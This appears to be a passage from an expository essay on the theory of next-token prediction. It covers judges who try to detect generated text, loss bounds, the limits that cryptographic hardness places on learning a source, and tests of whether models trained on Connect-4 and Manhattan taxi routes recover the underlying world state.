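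None of this helps if the training cannot produce the corrected model. Suppose we model people's ages by choosing a maximum m and giving every age from 0 to m the same probability. The log loss is lowest at m = 119, the age of the oldest living person when Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote, since any smaller m gives that person a probability of zero and makes the loss infinite. But then a sixth of the model's people are at least 100 years old. The judge can easily see that this is wrong, but no choice of m fixes it without making the loss infinite.

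Neural networks are more flexible, because a large network can contain a smaller one. If some network can detect the model, attaching it to the model gives a larger network with a lower loss. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that one may as well train a larger model from the start.

### Judges who read a passage

Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoided this problem by considering judges who see only the real beginning of a text and one further token. The sum then covers only the vocabulary, and their procedure for correcting a model runs in polynomial time. But these judges miss many faults. A passage can contradict itself or become ungrammatical even when each word is a plausible choice after the words before it.

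Cao and Vempala let the judge read further. We take a real document y of n tokens and cut it at some position i. The judge sees everything before the cut, followed by k more tokens, which are either the document's own or the model's attempt at continuing from the same place. If d is 1 when the judge says "machine" and 0 otherwise, the advantage is

$$a(d,p,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\big]-d_i(y)\Big)\right]$$

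It is how much more often the judge labels the model's continuation "machine" than it does the real one, averaged over documents and cut points.

The window k limits how much new text the judge reads, but the judge may still use the whole beginning of the document. This matters because English has structure over long distances. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the next token keeps getting easier to predict as the context grows beyond 1,000 symbols, and that in some kinds of text this shows no sign of levelling off. A judge with a window of 100 tokens can therefore check whether a continuation fits something mentioned thousands of words earlier. But it can't compare two passages the model wrote if they are too far apart to fit in the window together.

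Cao and Vempala prove that if such a judge has an advantage of α, there is a corrected model whose log loss is lower by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

per token. The correction is the one above, applied window by window. Windows that start at neighbouring tokens overlap, so we can't correct them all at once. We sort them instead into k groups according to where they start, so that the windows within a group lie end to end, and pick the group on which the judge does best. It contains about n/k windows, and correcting each one saves about α²/2, which would make α²/(2k) per token. The proven bound is half that.

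A harder problem is that the judge gives a verdict only after k tokens, while the model has to choose the first token straight away. To make rejected passages rarer, the corrected model needs the probability that each possible next token will lead to one. In the proof, it computes this by running the judge on every possible k-token continuation.

The networks in the theorem are *recurrent*, which means that they read one token at a time and keep what they need from the past in a fixed set of nodes, their memory. A recurrent network can try out a continuation on a second copy of its memory and then return to the first. So the corrected network needs only the original network, a spare copy of its memory, the judge's network, a copy of the judge's memory, and 7k + 25 further nodes. (The obvious construction copies the whole network, which would double its size with every correction.)

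### What a flat loss curve implies

So far someone has had to supply the judge. The last step removes that requirement. Let L₁ be the lowest log loss that any network of a certain size can reach, and L₂ the lowest for a network slightly larger, with room for the correction. If some judge had an advantage of α against the best smaller network, the corrected network would fit within the larger size, so L₂ would be at most L₁ − α²/(4k). Turning this around gives

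$$\alpha \le \sqrt{4k\,(L_1-L_2)}$$

If the loss barely improves when the network grows, no judge in the class, including those nobody has thought of, can detect the smaller network. For ε = 0.1, the improvement has to be less than 0.000025 nats per token (0.01/400) for windows of 100 tokens, and less than 0.0000025 for windows of 1,000 tokens.

The loss can't keep dropping by that much. A model that gives every token the same probability has a log loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens, and the loss can't go below zero. So with ε = 0.1 and k = 100, at most about 460,000 steps up in size can each lower the loss by 0.000025 or more. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a range with ten times as many steps, which gives a 90% chance of success on the first comparison.

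*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) had used the same reasoning for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. If a network fails a calibration test, a somewhat larger network that contains the test has a lower squared loss. Minimising the loss over networks of a suitable size therefore produces a multicalibrated network without anyone choosing the tests.

The bound from Pinsker's inequality depends instead on the excess loss, and it weakens quickly as the window grows. With an excess of 0.1 nats per token, the bound is useless for windows of 20 tokens or more. With 0.01 nats, it is useless for windows of 200 or more. Developers can't measure that excess for human writing, but they can measure how much the loss drops from one model to the next.

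The two approaches differ most for a source with a secret key. The coin-tossing imitator has an excess loss of 0.69 nats per bit, so Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee from the third bit onwards. But no efficient predictor can lower that loss appreciably, so no efficient judge can tell the imitator's output from the source's.

### What "slightly larger" hides

The theorem's model is much larger than the judges it fools. Its size grows in proportion to the judge's, and also with k² and 1/ε⁴. With the constants in the proof, a window of 100 tokens, a tolerance of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the model needs at least 3.6 trillion times as many nodes as the judge. A tighter proof might reduce this ratio a lot. Even so, the guarantee would not cover a judge as large as the model, such as another language model of the same generation.

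The running time is a more serious obstacle. The corrected network is only slightly larger than the original, but it goes through every possible continuation before each token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations, so it may take about 10⁵⁰² times as many steps per token as the original. The theorem compares the best network of one size with the best network of the next size *given that much more time*, so a developer who trains two ordinary networks and finds the larger one hardly better has not made this comparison.

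Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some sources, such as texts that state a large number and then list its prime factors. For sources with a more convenient structure, they suggest that dynamic programming or random sampling might replace the full enumeration.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in many small steps and is not guaranteed to find that minimum. Even a small shortfall can greatly weaken the result. Suppose the larger size would improve the lowest loss by only 0.000025 nats per token, but training stops 0.001 nats per token above the minimum. The same argument then allows a judge with an advantage of up to 0.64.

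Next-token training can also fall much further short of producing an accurate predictor. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Nagarajan and Bachmann, 2024) describes a minimal planning task on which both a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and Mamba, a newer and quite different architecture, failed. During training, a model sees the correct answer so far at every step. It can fit the data by using clues from that partial answer without learning to plan, and then fail when it has to produce the whole answer itself. It fails because it never learned to predict the next token accurately, not because small errors accumulate.

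Training data are finite too, while the theorem concerns the average loss over everything the source might produce. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents are needed.

### Transformers and looking ahead

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide perhaps the nearest counterpart for transformers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They consider one family of tests, those of the model's confidence in its answers. They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model passes if its most common answer is right as often as its confidence implies, for example 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%.

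A model that fails this calibration test can be detected. Suppose the model gives its favourite answer to those questions 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. A judge who knows the favourite can say "machine" whenever it appears, which will happen for 70% of the model's answers and 60% of the correct ones. By the 2022 lemma, a correction to the model's probabilities would lower the loss on these questions by at least 0.005 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that training makes such corrections when they are easy to learn.

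A correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. This look-ahead is the slow step in Cao and Vempala's construction. It is simple for "What is the capital of France?", but for a maths problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning, the model would have to predict the likely results before doing the work.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the results fit this account well. Nearly all the *base models*, which have had only next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. When base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became poorly calibrated. In a further test, models that could more easily learn to predict their own answers were also better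 calibrated.

The restriction to recurrent networks is probably the least important of the theorem's limits, because transformers also seem to pass tests that need easy look-ahead and fail some that need hard look-ahead. Still, calibration on short questions is a small part of what a judge could check.

### When the model continues its own text

In the definition of advantage, the k new tokens always follow a real beginning. But a chatbot writing a thousand-token answer is soon continuing its own words, and small early errors may lead it into contexts unlike anything in its training data.

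The hybrid argument, which replaces the windows of a real text one at a time with the model's, does not extend the guarantee. A judge that tests one window this way has to let the model write all the later ones, so it has to contain the model, and the judges in the theorem are too small to do so.

In practice, long outputs do drift. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the best language models of the time, despite their low loss, produced text that became steadily less predictable as it went on. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models still have this problem. (Steven Cao, the first author, is not the Cao of the theorem.) They gave base models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a program and let each continue up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then compared two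 averages that are equal for a perfect predictor: the model's log loss on the human continuation, and its entropy, which is its expected log loss on its own text.

In these models, the entropy started near the log loss and then climbed, while the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. According to the fitted trend, making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap between the two by only about 11% on articles and stories, but by half on programs. The largest models had about 70 billion parameters, so applying the trend to today's biggest models means extrapolating.

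Cao and colleagues explain the difference by rare words. A model has to give some probability to many words that it has seen only once, and when it happens to produce one, it may go off course. If the frequency of the word of rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a word seen only once in m training examples shrinks like

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For programs, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3.

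This drift is consistent with the theorem, because the measurement uses the model's own probabilities, which makes the judge as large as the model, and it covers hundreds of tokens that follow the model's own text. But the drift does show that a model can have a low next-token loss and still produce long outputs that gradually stop looking human.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if one of the models training can choose matches the source exactly, then with enough data the error in whole texts does not grow with their length. If none does, next-token training may pick a model whose error grows with length, even when a much better one was available. Any training objective that adds up a loss for each token has this weakness. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid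 it entirely, even for a simple class of models. Cao and Vempala do not require an exact match, but their guarantee is weaker, because it covers only small judges that read short windows after real text. They can also enlarge the model until the loss stops improving.

Someone who deliberately steers the model poses a further problem. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) considers predictors that choose moves against an opponent. A player has low regret if it does nearly as well as if it had always played the single move that was best in hindsight. Any predictor can be turned into a low-regret player by changing the training distribution so slightly that no training procedure could efficiently detect the change from samples. Two predictors can therefore behave very differently once an opponent leads them into unusual histories, even though we can hardly tell them apart by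 their log loss on real data.

### Training after prediction

People rarely chat with a base model. After next-token training, developers usually train the model to follow instructions, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. The resulting model no longer minimises log loss on human text, so the theorem does not apply to it. This seems to be the most important limit for deployed models, followed by the requirement that the text before the window be real.

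Cao and colleagues found that instruction training stops the upward drift in entropy but raises the log loss on human text, and that the largest models end up too predictable. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, still with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers was much less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

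Most systems alter even a base model's predictions when generating text. To keep long outputs coherent, they leave out the least likely tokens at each step or make the likely ones even likelier. This improves the text but reduces its variety, and a judge with enough samples could notice that the rare words are missing.

Later training can also push a model towards indistinguishability. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a student model gets a reward when a judge attributes its answer to a teacher model. The judge did so more often by the end of all twelve training runs. The rate rose from 66% to 78% on database queries, but only from 17.6% to 22.3% on common-sense questions, where the judge recognised just 34.7% of the teacher's own answers. The students' earlier training, whatever it was, had left them detectable, and rewards from a judge could still improve them.

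### What the loss cannot distinguish

If all the theorem's conditions held, the model would pass every test in the class. The hallway lamp from the first section shows how little this implies about what is inside the model. One predictor of the lamp was a table that covered logs of up to ten presses and gave even odds after that. Suppose one report in 10,000 comes after more than ten presses. Fixing the table would then reduce its average loss by 0.0001 × ln 2, or about 0.00007 nats per report. For judges who see one new report and a tolerance of 0.1, improvements below 0.0025 nats don't count under the theorem, so the table passes even though it can't predict the lamp's state from the eleventh press on.

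Minimising the loss at a limited size may well favour predictors that keep track of whether the lamp is on, because remembering this takes one bit and a table takes many. But the theorem does not depend on such tracking, and its proof gives no reason to expect it, because the networks it constructs succeed by containing judges and running them on every possible continuation.

The theorem has even less to do with mechanism match. The two predictors that never lose track of the lamp have exactly the same log loss, but only one of them works the way the lamp does.

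## What can computational hardness keep a predictor from learning about its source?

A predictor can reach the lowest loss any efficient program can achieve and still contain no information about how its data was produced. This happens when the source is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string. Computational hardness can also expose a predictor, because a person can easily write texts that no efficient predictor could continue correctly, and a judge with a calculator can spot the mistakes.

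### Data that an efficient predictor must treat as noise

Suppose that every document is 1,000 bits long, and that the source produces each one by running a good pseudorandom generator on a new 128-bit key. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half has a log loss of 1 bit per bit. (This uses base-2 logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.) With unlimited computing power, a predictor could do much better by listing all 2¹²⁸ keys and crossing out those that disagree with the bits so far. The first 128 bits or so would still look random. After that, hardly any keys would be left, and the predictor could get almost all of the other 870 bits right. Its total loss would be about 128 bits, or 0.128 per bit.

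Fortnow (2026) proved in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that if an efficient predictor does at least as well as uniform guessing on the generator's output, it must itself be almost uniform, so it can't pick up even a slight pattern. The theorem covers any network of reasonable size, whatever its weights and however long it took to find them.

The proof turns the predictor into a judge. Let μ(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to a string x of n bits, and let

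$$f(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} - n$$

The function f(x) is the predictor's loss on x minus the loss of uniform guessing. Averaged over the generator's output, f is at most zero, because we assumed that the predictor does at least as well as uniform guessing. Averaged over truly random strings, f is the KL divergence of the predictor from the uniform source, which is at least zero.

But anyone who can run the predictor can compute f. If the two averages differed noticeably, a judge could tell the generator from coin tosses by computing the predictor's loss on a sample and saying "random" more often when the loss is high. No such judge exists for a good generator, so the averages must be almost equal, which forces both to be almost zero.

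Suppose the predictor never gives a bit a probability below 1/1,024. Its loss on a document is then at most 10,000 bits, and the judge can output "random" with probability equal to the loss divided by 10,000. If no judge of this size has an advantage above 10⁻¹², the predictor's average losses on the source's documents and on coin tosses differ by at most 10⁻⁸ bits. Pinsker's inequality then implies that even a judge with unlimited computation has an advantage of less than 0.0001 in telling the predictor's output from coin tosses.

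The proof needs a lower limit on the predictor's probabilities, because the divergence could be enormous if the predictor gave even one string a probability near zero. Fortnow points out that neural networks normally have such a limit, since their last step gives every token a positive probability. He also shows that even without the limit, the statistical distance between the predictor and the uniform source is negligible.

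When this predictor is used as an imitator, it tosses coins, and no efficient judge can tell its output from the source's. Yet it doesn't model the generator in any of the three senses. It doesn't match the generator statistically, because its probabilities are badly wrong for most of each document. It doesn't recover the generator's state, because the generator's key determines its future output and the predictor treats all keys alike. And tossing coins doesn't correspond to anything the generator does.

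Fortnow regards this as a strength of machine learning. He quotes Laplace, who wrote in the 18th century that people use probability to make up for their ignorance of the causes of events and their inability to analyse them. A program that must predict the next bit outright would be wrong half the time on this source, but one that gives probabilities can be as accurate as its computing power allows.

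### Low loss and the lowest reachable loss

Fortnow ends with a puzzle in which a good efficient predictor exists but no efficient training could find it. AES, a standard encryption method, scrambles data in 128-bit blocks, which anyone with the key can unscramble. Suppose each document consists of a scrambled block followed by the original, and the key is the same in every document. A small network with the key in its weights could unscramble the first half of a document and predict the second half perfectly. But a training method would have to break AES to find that network from the documents.

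The table compares the log loss on these two sources with that on a fair coin, in bits per bit, assuming that the generator and AES are secure.

| Source | Unlimited predictor | Best efficient predictor | Best that efficient training can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 bits from a new 128-bit key each time | 0.128 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled block, then the original, always with the same key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

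A developer who trained on any of these sources would see the loss settle at 1 bit per bit. For the coin, the predictor has nothing left to capture. For the generator, this is the lowest loss a bounded predictor can reach, but it is almost eight times the source's entropy. A predictor that can't be improved within its computational bounds may therefore still be far from its source.

AES causes a further problem for the last section's argument from flat loss curves, which compares the *best* network of each size. The best network's loss would halve once the network was big enough to hold the key and a decryption program, but the loss of the networks the developer trained would not drop. From that flat curve, the developer could wrongly conclude that no judge of moderate size could detect the model. A judge who had the key would decrypt the first half of each document, compare it with the second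 half, and almost never be wrong.

The entropy of human text is unknown, so some of a language model's remaining loss on it may likewise come from structure that is too hard to compute or to find.

### An imitator with too little variety

In Fortnow's theorem the source has hidden structure and the imitator has none. The reverse can also happen. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies generators trained against a judge, like the GANs in the last section. It shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that even with unlimited data and perfect training, such a generator can fool every judge network of reasonable size while its output is not close to the real distribution.

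They measure closeness by *Wasserstein distance*. This is the largest difference between two sources' average scores under any scoring rule whose score changes no faster than the sample itself. Unlike statistical distance, it stays small when the differences are too fine to matter, such as a tiny shift in the brightness of every pixel.

Chen and colleagues assume that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, meaning ones in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of key bits. A network with a few layers can compute such a generator. They use it to build a generator network whose output stays a fixed distance from the target, even though every polynomial-size judge network's advantage in telling the two apart shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial. The judges may be far deeper and larger than the generator. The result holds for a wide range of targets, including ones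 that some other network of modest size could reproduce exactly.

The generator is far from its target because its 128-bit key lets it produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit strings. Nearly every random 1,000-bit string differs from each of these outputs in more than 280 positions. A judge with unlimited computing power could score each sample by its distance from the nearest possible output, which is zero for the generator's strings and large for almost all random ones. A judge would have to compute this distance to notice that the generator lacks nearly all of the target's variety.

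Chen and colleagues also tested a generator proposed by Goldreich, in which each output bit combines five bits of the key. A neural network trained by standard methods couldn't tell the generator's output from random bits. One network's failure is only weak evidence that others would fail, but proofs are hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues show that proving without assumptions that some generator fools even rather small and shallow networks would have settled questions about circuits that had been open for decades.

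Next-token training offers some protection against this lack of variety. Chen's generator would assign zero probability to almost every real sample, so its log loss would be infinite. A next-token predictor also couldn't output this generator's probabilities, because computing the probability of the next bit would mean breaking the generator. Lack of variety is therefore mainly a danger when a model is trained to pass a judge's test instead of to minimise log loss.

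### A product before its factors

Fortnow distinguishes between sources that an efficient program can *sample*, by producing examples with the right frequencies, and sources whose probabilities it can compute. A next-token predictor does both, but a source only has to produce examples. If one-way functions exist, some sources can be sampled efficiently even though their probabilities can't be computed efficiently. For example, pick x at random, apply a one-way function f, and write down f(x) followed by x. This takes very little computation, but predicting x from f(x) would require inverting f, which is hard because f is one-way.

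Cao and Vempala work this out for multiplication. Their source picks two random primes of equal length and writes a sentence such as "The prime factors of 323 are 17 × 19", but with much larger numbers. The source never has to factor anything, because it starts with the primes and multiplies them. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to recover the primes from it.

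They assume that, for large enough numbers, no efficient program can factor more than 1% of such products. The output of any efficient next-token predictor is therefore at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the source. The predictor can't avoid this by writing only products it has a reasonable chance of factoring, because the source spreads its probability over all the products and at most about 1% of them can be that easy. If the predictor had any reasonable chance of factoring a given product, it could check its answers by multiplying and try again until it succeeded, so that product would count toward the 1%.

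Hardness makes the predictor's ignorance detectable here, although it hid that ignorance in the pseudorandom generator example. If we give the predictor the beginning of a real document, a judge only has to multiply the predictor's two factors and compare the result with the product. A developer could still use this judge to lower the predictor's loss, as in the last section, but the correction would involve trying every possible factor.

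The failure would also be visible in the predictor's loss. For numbers of the size used in encryption, the excess loss would be hundreds of bits on the first factor and almost zero on the second, because the predictor could find the second by dividing the number by the first.

An imitator has to factor only when somebody else chooses the product. If it writes the whole document itself, it could store a long list of products with their factors and copy one out each time. Its statistical distance from the source would still be almost 1, but the sampling argument of Trevisan and colleagues shows that a long enough random list fools every judge up to a given size.

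Private notes are a neater way around the problem. A model that can write text the reader doesn't see could choose two primes there, multiply them, and then write the sentence in the usual order. Many current systems reason in such notes before they answer. The notes help a model imitate people, because it can choose its own primes, but they don't help it predict the rest of a sentence that a person has already begun.

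The example depends on factoring being hard. The AI companies' discoveries mentioned in the first section raise some doubt about this, but Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, the best-known encryption method based on factoring. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently. If factoring turned out to be easy, the example could instead use any function that was still one-way.

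### Is predicting people harder than being one?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) drew a much broader conclusion from cases like this. He was arguing against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He pointed out that the internet probably contains lists of products with their prime factors. It also contains texts paired with their *hashes*, short fingerprints that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone can produce such a pair, but predicting the text from the hash requires breaking the hash function.

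Yudkowsky then extended the point to ordinary writing. A model has to predict the results reported in a scientific paper, which the paper's writers did not have to do. People spend hours on a text that a model has to predict one token at a time. The model also has to anticipate which errors people will make, though it need not be prone to them itself, just as an actress who plays a careless person need not be careless. Someone who makes up a nonsense word only has to say it, but a predictor has to work out which word it will be. Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they came to think as humans do.

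Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, agreed in a comment that the task doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but rejected the reasoning that followed. Brains also try to predict what their senses will tell them, and with no limit on performance, that task is just as hard as predicting text. Physicists at a particle collider, for example, have to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of collisions. According to Kulveit, people and language models differ in which data they predict, how they are built and how their resources are limited.

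Kulveit's more important objection is that a bounded predictor has to use its computing power where it reduces errors most, and would waste it on someone's nonsense words or random slips. People would like to predict lottery numbers, but that tells us little about how they think. Systematic errors are different, because the simplest way to predict them may be to imitate the process that causes them. A predictor could then come to think like a person in some respects.

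Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player with no skill can win a third of the time by ignoring the message and picking at random. We can therefore infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly.

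Fortnow's theorem, which came three years later, supports Kulveit and Christiano on this point. The best an efficient predictor can do with hashes or the output of a generator is to give uniform probabilities, which is easy and doesn't require learning to break codes. A task can push a predictor beyond human ability only where some improvement is within its reach and training can find it.

There may still be a lot of room for such improvements. Tom Shlomi observed in the same discussion that texts often give outcomes before causes. He argued that if records of chess games name the winner first, a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level when told that its side will win. This seems too optimistic, because the records are of games between people. Knowing the result should favour the better moves that people play, without making the play perfect. Shlomi also mentioned texts that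 give the output of a logic circuit before its inputs. Predicting those perfectly would require solving some of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and he doubted that any realistic training would achieve it.

Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about what it showed. One complained that the title describes what the models are, while the argument only describes their training task. The same reviewer noted that Yudkowsky had settled in the comments for the weaker claim that being a human is not enough to do the task. Another thought the weaker claim was always the point, namely that text prediction keeps rewarding ability after a model reaches human level. Read this way, the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the resulting model would think unlike a person. That depends on which way of predicting takes the least computation.

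Christiano suggested a test of how much a model relies on human reasoning. We could ask it to predict how a news story will turn out, both directly and by predicting how a person would reason about it. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human reasoning. He expected a mixture, since models know many things about news stories that people don't, but thought that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work.

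### How far people resemble these sources

Some human writing contains cryptography, such as hashes, passwords and encrypted messages. A predictor that treats these as noise misses little that matters about people.

Milder versions of the product-before-factors problem are much more common. A detective novelist usually decides who the murderer is and then plants the clues, but the predictor reads the clues before learning the answer. Puzzle setters often start from the solution too. In Twenty Questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. At every question, a predictor without private notes has to estimate how likely a "yes" is across all the objects that fit the answers so far.

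These tasks are harder for a predictor than for the person who produces the text, but much easier than factoring. Good readers sometimes guess the murderer, and a predictor can do fairly well by giving each suspect a sensible probability. When factoring a large product, however, a partial idea of the factors is almost worthless.

Many of a predictor's errors come from missing information rather than limited computation. In Yudkowsky's example of news stories, a model usually can't predict what happened on a particular day because the text before the story doesn't contain that information. The same is true of a writer's mood, or a conversation the writer had that morning. For the predictor, these are part of the source's entropy, and even a predictor with unlimited computing power would have to guess.

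The brain's output may still contain some regularity that no efficient observer can detect. We can't rule this out by saying that people are too simple to behave like a cipher, since a local generator is far simpler than a brain. There is also no general theorem guaranteeing that the brain's workings can be learned from its output. Fortnow describes a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that a method for learning arbitrary circuits from examples would break cryptography.

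A better reason for doubt is that people predict each other. We know roughly what will embarrass a friend or how a colleague will answer an email. If brains are computers of limited power, then whatever one person can predict about another, some program of limited power can predict too. Hardness could then hide only the regularities that other people also miss.

AES shows a gap in this argument. People might predict each other using something they all share, such as a common biology, just as two people with the same key can read each other's messages. A predictor trained only on text would have to infer the shared part without having it, which can be infeasible, as it is for an AES key. But AES was designed so that a nearly correct key is useless, whereas even a rough idea of hunger or embarrassment improves predictions about people. Training can therefore start from a rough idea and refine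 it.

Computational hardness seems unlikely to keep a language model from learning much of what people notice about one another. It could easily keep a model from learning how the brain produces people's behaviour, since many different mechanisms can lead to the same predictable patterns.

### Prediction without cryptographic hardness

All the barriers in this section depend on one-way functions or something similar. If no one-way functions existed, efficient prediction would be possible for a very wide range of sources. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, credit Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin with this idea, which dates from 1990. Hirahara and Nanashima worked it out in 2023, with a predictor that succeeds on the output of most randomly chosen programs. Conversely, a predictor that good would break any one-way function.

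A 2025 theorem covers every source that an efficient program can produce. It requires a method for estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. Such a method would exist if problems whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve on average.

The approach goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict the next symbol by favouring continuations that short programs can produce. No computer can carry out his method, even in principle. Hirahara and Nanashima limit the programs' running time. They also split the history into an earlier part, which the programs may consult as stored advice, and a later part, which the predictor extends.

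Suppose that it takes s bits to describe the program behind the data. The predictor should come within a statistical distance ε of the correct probabilities for the next item, except in a fraction δ of rounds. Apart from a constant factor, the number of rounds needed is

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta}$$

For a source that takes a million bits to describe, with ε and δ both 0.1, this comes to a billion rounds times the constant. The number of rounds doesn't depend on how long the source's program runs, but the predictor's running time does. With δ at 0.1, that time may grow like the tenth power of the source's running time, or faster. The source may also have a hidden state that changes after every item, as a person's mood does.

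Few researchers expect the world to be like this. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. This means that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, has no small formula-like circuit built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result doesn't show that one-way functions exist, but it is a step towards proofs of hardness.

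Fortnow points out that AI already delivers many of the benefits that people expected from a proof that P = NP, while cryptography remains secure. Complexity theorists had thought this combination was impossible. He thinks it is possible because models don't need perfect answers and can give probabilities for whatever is too complex to work out.

Even if one-way functions don't exist, a predictor of people might run short of data. If describing a person took a trillion bits (an arbitrary figure), the formula would require 10¹⁵ rounds, times the constant, for ε and δ of 0.1. Fortnow estimates that current models are trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is somewhat less, and those tokens come from many different people.

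## Does accurate prediction show that a model has recovered the world behind its data?

One version of Connect-4 uses a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players take turns dropping discs into the columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. But Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that it will still propose a legal move in more than 99% of states. No column is full in 99.3% of the possible combinations of column heights.

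In the last section, cryptography could hide a source's workings from every efficient predictor, but here anyone can work out the board's state by counting the moves in each column. The predictor does well without counting because the count rarely matters. If both players choose at random among the legal columns, the predictor's probabilities are exactly right until a column fills up, which usually happens only in the last few hundred moves.

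### Sequences that separate two states

If a predictor got the set of legal moves right after every possible history, it would have recovered the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues prove this for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them (a *finite automaton*). A continuation is legal if each of its moves is legal in turn, so a predictor that is right about every single move is also right about every continuation.

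The rest follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton that describes a game, any two states have a separating sequence, a series of moves that is legal from one state but not from the other. A predictor that is always right about continuations must therefore distinguish two histories exactly when they lead to different states.

This argument fails if the predictor makes even rare mistakes. Suppose two boards differ only in column 3, which holds 990 discs on one board and 980 on the other. The shortest sequence that separates them is eleven discs in a row into column 3, so testing only the next move reveals no difference. For another pair of boards, the shortest separating sequence has only four moves, but Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that fail to separate them.

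They built two tests on this idea. In both, a model "accepts" a sequence if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state, has the model continue the first, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after the second. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of true separating sequences that also separate the two histories for the model, and its precision is the share of the model's separating sequences that are true ones. The one-seventh predictor treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a distinction recall of zero.

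### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the tests to a real map. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned routes between them into sequences of directions, such as "east" or "north". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One training set contained the shortest route for each ride, a second added random variation to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on as many as 91 million routes. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

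The models did very well on the usual measures but scored much lower on the new tests. On the usual measures, their top choice for the next turn was almost always legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. More than 90% of the time, a simple decoder could also identify the current intersection from the models' *activations*, the numbers they compute on the way to an output.

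| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

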